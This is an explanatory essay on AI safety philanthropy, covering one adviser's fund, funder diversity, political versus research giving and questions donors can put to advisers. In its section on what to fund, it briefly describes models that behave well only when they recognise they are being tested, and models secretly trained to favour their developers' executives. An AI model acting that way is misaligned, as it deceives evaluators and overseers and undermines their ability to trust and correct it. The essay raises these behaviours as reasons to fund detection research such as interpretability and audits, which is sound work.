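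The most serious objection is that having more funders gives harmful projects, as well as good ones, more chances to get money. If each funder has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, the risk is 5% with a single funder, but with fifteen independent funders the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Lewars points out that a lone funder can also make a terrible grant, with no peer to object. He expects fewer than fifteen funders of Coefficient's size and wants them to compare notes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tried something similar in 2026, when it asked a panel of nine outside organisations, which had no veto, for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants.

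The new donors may also not be very different from the existing ones. Coefficient was already advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety in 2025, and is expanding that service. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it also recommended $400,000 over two years to EIP, which John later joined, for fundraising, philanthropic advising, research and outreach on AI governance. The field's dominant funder was thus helping to pay for the search for other funders. That is sensible if it wants more funders in the field, but it would be a problem if EIP's donors ended up making only grants that Coefficient could have chosen. One can check by looking for grants that Coefficient had declined or would never have considered.

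Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) takes a much harsher view and describes AI safety funding as money passed around a self-selecting community. Its argument is weak where it treats Anthropic's huge value as proof that safety isn't short of money, because investors' money pays for building AI, and METR couldn't accept it anyway. The criticism of the community as self-selecting is harder to dismiss. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation as Redwood's chief scientist, is now on METR's staff. New donors can fund more organisations long before there are enough new people to run them.

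### Different donors, different aims

Humanity AI is an example of funding from a different kind of donor. Ten US foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar, announced it in October 2025 and committed $500 million over five years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes the aim as reducing the developers' control over the technology, which fits John's call for donors who are wary of the tech industry.

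At $100 million a year, Humanity AI would rank alongside Macroscopic and Astralis. But the MacArthur Foundation's announcement lists Humanity AI's areas as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Humanity AI aims to protect artists' work from theft and to see AI improve jobs instead of replacing them. The announcement's examples under security are driverless cars and automated lending decisions. None of this is alignment research or defence against engineered pandemics, two areas John's fund supports.

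The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and also supports METR, and work on democracy could overlap with John's concern about concentrated power. But it would be a mistake to count the whole $500 million as AI safety funding. Because John is asking for donors of every kind, he has to expect many of them to fund something else.

John doesn't think wider giving should come with wider control over the money. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone had argued that the movement's funds in a meaningful sense belong to the people who gave up the chance to earn that money and worked on its causes instead. John, writing as tylermjohn, rejected this because he saw no sign that workers and donors had agreed to it, even tacitly. If they had, he thought, the workers would have a claim. He also thought the broader argument for democratic control went too far, because it implied that the whole world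 should control the money, not just one community.

John also argued that the usual case for democracy starts from coercion. States need people's consent because they force them to obey, but donors force nobody. John once proposed citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, but that is consistent with this view because the assemblies were meant to guide governments. Berger makes a related argument to Smith, that philanthropy is well suited to causes with strong ethical arguments but no majority behind them.

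The point about coercion works well for a grant to a laboratory but less well for AI governance, where a donor may be funding a campaign for a law that would bind people who had no say in the grant.

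## What does John advise a new donor to do?

In *The Foundation Layer*, John advises new donors on what to fund and how to give. His funding advice covers the same five areas that the Foundation Layer Fund supports.

### What to fund

In alignment science, it is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it reliably follows instructions, because it may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Interpretability researchers look inside the model instead. A researcher might record the activity of the model's artificial neurons, find a pattern that appears when the model gives false answers despite having the information to answer correctly, then suppress that pattern to see whether the answers become honest. A donor could pay for a year of that researcher's time and computing. The grant reduces risk if the researcher finds a dependable sign of deception and developers check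 for it before releasing a model. But the donor can't make a company delay a profitable release over the findings.

A donor who would rather not pick the researcher could ask about joining a larger programme. UK AISI lists smaller organisations, such as Halcyon Futures and Sympatico Ventures, among the backers of its Alignment Project.

Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous abilities, such as expert help with a bioweapon, from spreading to anyone who wants them. Regulators need to detect an ability before they can restrict it. They have the authority to test advanced models but don't yet have the means to test for the right risks or compare results, so Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026 to help them. If a better test exposes a dangerous ability before release, the developer can add safeguards or limit access. The test is much less useful once people have downloaded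 a model and can run it themselves. John also includes technology for verifying treaties, such as equipment that would show how much computing a data centre uses for training. This technology is useful only if governments agree to limits.

The third area is defence against AI-enabled pandemics. An attacker with AI's help might design a germ that existing vaccines don't cover, so the most useful defences work against germs nobody has seen before. A donor could fund trials of germ-killing ultraviolet lamps in hospitals, or a stockpile of reusable respirators for people who run power and water systems. Both would slow an outbreak whoever started it, and neither needs an AI company's cooperation. John has worked in this area himself. In *Philanthropic advising*, a 2025 funding request, he says the biosecurity prize that Manifund liked was meant to be the largest ever.

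It is harder to find grants that address concentration of power. A president or chief executive who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and staff, any of whom can refuse, but obedient AI systems could replace them. John's proposed remedies include model audits, human oversight of advanced AI, and economic mechanism design, or writing the rules of markets and other institutions so that self-interested people produce a good result. A donor could pay auditors to look for signs that a developer has secretly trained a model to favour its own executives, which would make that riskier to attempt.

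Forethought, which researches these dangers, is also seeking donations. Its *Donate* reports that the organization's work, which covers AI-enabled coups, has informed AI companies' plans and drawn more than 100,000 views. Those results show that people read the research and some used it, but a donor has to guess how much it has reduced the risk of a coup.

The last area is talent and infrastructure. In forum comments written as tylermjohn, and drawing on several hiring rounds, John said that effective altruist organisations had too many junior applicants, most of them unqualified, and too few managers to train them. His advice, which he called probably too strong, was never to apply for such jobs and to get so good at something that the organisations come looking. If that imbalance persists, a fellowship for an experienced manager from another industry would do more than another course for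 students. Infrastructure includes routine work such as accounting. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting safety projects, lists hosts such as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which handles operations for university research groups.

### Ways to give

After choosing an area, a donor has to decide how to give money to it. The guide's options require different amounts of time, expertise and trust.

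| Route | Time | Expertise | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving through a fund | Hours | Enough to judge the manager's record | The manager chooses every grant |
| Using an adviser | Regular meetings | Enough to question a recommendation | The adviser decides what the donor sees |
| Granting directly | Days or weeks per grant | Knowledge of the field and its people | The grantee has to spend the money well |
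| Political giving | Short bursts set by votes and elections | Politics and campaign law | The group may have to keep its plans private |
| Investing in safety companies | Months to choose, years to get money back | Business as well as AI safety | The founders have to stay committed to safety |

A donor who doesn't know a field will struggle to judge which advisers do, even though relying on an adviser looks like the safe choice for a busy person. In Chen and Habryka's *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oliver Habryka calls philanthropy "one of the most cursed games in existence" and says rich people usually begin by imagining a foundation and hiring somebody on the open market to run it. Advisers also disagree about what their job is. When Cari Tuna was starting out, people often told her to follow her passions, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Tuna thought that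 if every major donor did so, philanthropy would miss some of its best chances to help.

Direct granting suits people who already know the work. *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025) describes about $460,000 in grants, including $100,000 of Manifund's money, made by someone who had just sold OpenAI shares for the first time. The donor first tried to give on behalf of the whole AI safety community, but ended up backing projects that they were unusually excited about. They reasoned that they had a tiny share of the field's money but had spent years developing their own views, so they could add most by acting on those views. A newcomer doesn't have such views yet and would do better to start with a fund.

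Many people will soon face this choice. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. They could make a few small grants over the winter to learn whose advice is reliable.

Unlike a grant, an investment in a safety company may return the donor's money, which can then be used again. But it is hard to tell whether the investment changes anything. If a venture capitalist would have bought the same stake, the company ends up with the same money either way. The donor adds more by backing a company that ordinary investors find too slow or too small, but is then more likely to lose money. Owning shares in a company can also make it awkward to criticise the company in public.

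### Is political money scarcer than research money?

John's guide treats political giving as one route among several. In 2026 other people in the field went further and argued that c4 money is now much scarcer than money for research, and some urged individual donors to switch. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it can't fund election campaigns and faces tight limits on lobbying. Many other donors live outside the United States, want the tax deduction or dislike politics. Campaign law gives small donors an advantage as well. One person can give a candidate for Congress only $7,000 across a primary and a general election, so 500 people can give $3.5 million and a billionaire acting alone can still give only $7,000. (The billionaire can spend without limit through an independent group, so this advantage covers only money that the candidate controls.)

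The tax deduction is the simplest argument against switching from charities to c4 groups. Suppose it saves a donor 35 cents on each dollar. Giving $100,000 to a charity then costs the donor $65,000, but a c4 group would get only $65,000 at the same cost to the donor. Each c4 dollar would have to do about 1.5 times as much good to match the charity. Most Americans who give small amounts don't itemise their deductions, so they lose little by giving to a c4 group, and the argument for switching is strongest for them.

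Other objections are that lobbying can provoke opponents into lobbying harder, and that a law requiring safety tests does little if nobody has developed good tests. Part of the urgency also came from the midterm elections, which are now over. The shortage may also ease as AI workers sell their shares, since they already give to politics. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that donors at OpenAI had sided with their competitor, Anthropic. But any shares employees have put in donor-advised funds, which are accounts for money already committed to charity, can't go to c4 groups or campaigns. Research could therefore get most of the new money even if its donors come to care more about laws.

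### John's tests for small donors' charities

In another comment, tylermjohn proposed a platform where ordinary people could give to charities that reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. John would look for charities that pass three tests:

- **Scale.** The charity can use at least $10 million a year, and will carry on reliably for years without donors having to push it.
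- **Measurability.** The charity can set out, in numbers, how an extra dollar lowers the risk.
- **Smooth returns.** The value of an extra dollar changes gradually, so that small and large donors both get roughly what they expect.

The platform could then show donors cost-effectiveness estimates based on different values and assumptions. John suggests expressing the estimates in lives saved or in "microdooms" (one microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe).

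An invented example shows how much such an estimate depends on guesswork. If a charity spends $10 million a year and cuts the chance of extinction by 100 microdooms, or one in 10,000, a $100 gift cuts it by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, that saves eight expected lives. If the real effect is a thousand times smaller, saving one expected life costs $12,500. Nobody can observe how many microdooms the charity prevents, so the estimate could be a thousand times too high without anyone noticing.

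John's example for AI safety is a crowd-funded computing cluster, a large set of chips that safety researchers could share. It easily passes the scale test, because chips are expensive and need replacing every few years. Returns would be fairly smooth, since each extra $1 million would buy roughly the same amount of computing, but they would fall once the best projects had all they needed. Measurability is the weak point, because the cluster's managers could count the hours researchers used but would struggle to say how much those hours improved safety. John saw this problem and thought the cluster would be hard to model without good reports on what the research achieved.

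A small policy group, such as five people with a $1 million budget trying to get one bill passed, would do much worse. It couldn't use $10 million. Its returns would come in jumps, because $20,000 might change nothing while $150,000 would hire a lawyer who knows the committee. If the bill passed, a dozen other groups could also take credit. Yet a grant to the group might be excellent. The British parliamentary group that Cargill and John praised in 2021, which had one full-time staff member, would also have failed the scale test.

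The tests make sense for strangers giving $100 each, who can't interview the staff or replace a director who leaves. A large donor with an adviser can interview the staff, pay the lawyer's whole salary and stop funding the work if the bill fails. If that donor used John's tests as a general standard, they would reject much of the work where their time and money make the most difference. *Most donors get risk wrong*, a post by a donation adviser, describes a related mistake, in which people keep their wealth in very risky AI shares but are extremely cautious when they give it away.

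Some small donors give without waiting for a charity that passes. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that small donors gave $1.8 million to MIRI, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of superhuman AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of it. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that these matches run at a set rate up to a fixed total. If MIRI's rate was one to one, the last $200,000 of gifts brought in no matching money, so donors may want to ask how much of a match is left. MIRI missed its $6 million target, then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, more than five times what the small donors had given.

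### What has John's own grantmaking achieved?

The guide can lead donors to give to John's own fund, but it also covers ways of giving that don't fund it, including political giving. Many advisers in this field have a similar conflict of interest, which doesn't make the advice wrong but makes the fund's record more important.

John's reported record is "100+ grants" and "$70 million". The $70 million could be money John paid out, money John recommended and someone else paid, or money donors gave after John introduced them to a group. John earlier claimed responsibility for $60 million in grants over four years at Longview, where the donors make the final decision. If the $70 million includes those grants, most of it is probably other people's money that John helped direct, and only about $10 million came later. The average grant of up to $700,000 also suggests a few rich donors more than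 a public fund.

EIP was not paying out such sums before John arrived. Grantable's *Effective Institutions Project Inc*, which draws on tax filings, shows revenue of $1.7 million in 2024 and two grants that year totaling $42,000. These figures are too old to cover the Foundation Layer Fund, and some money may pass through EIP's host. Charity Navigator's *Effective Institutions Project Inc* gives no rating because Charity Navigator hasn't received the data it needs, so the missing rating doesn't count against EIP.

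When the Effective Institutions Project (EIP) launched an earlier fund, it separated the money it controlled directly from the opportunities it referred to other funders. Splitting the $70 million the same way would clear up most of the confusion. Even then, the total would measure only how much money moved, not how much the donors would have given anyway or what the money achieved.

The Foundation Layer Fund's donation page lists no grants or results. The fund is too new to have many results, and some grantees may need privacy, but it could still list its other grants. Founders Pledge and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both publish their grants.

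### Questions to ask a fund or adviser

The first two questions apply John's tests to a fund. The others come from the gaps in the record and the conflict of interest, not from John.

- What would you do with my $50,000, and what would change if I gave $500,000?
- What should I be able to see in two years if a grant has worked?
- How much of the money in your record did you pay out, how much did you recommend, and how much did you only help along?
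- Which of those grants would have happened without you?
- Can I see all of last year's grants, including the ones you regret?
- Who pays you, and do you gain if I choose your fund?
- Where would you send my money if your fund closed tomorrow?
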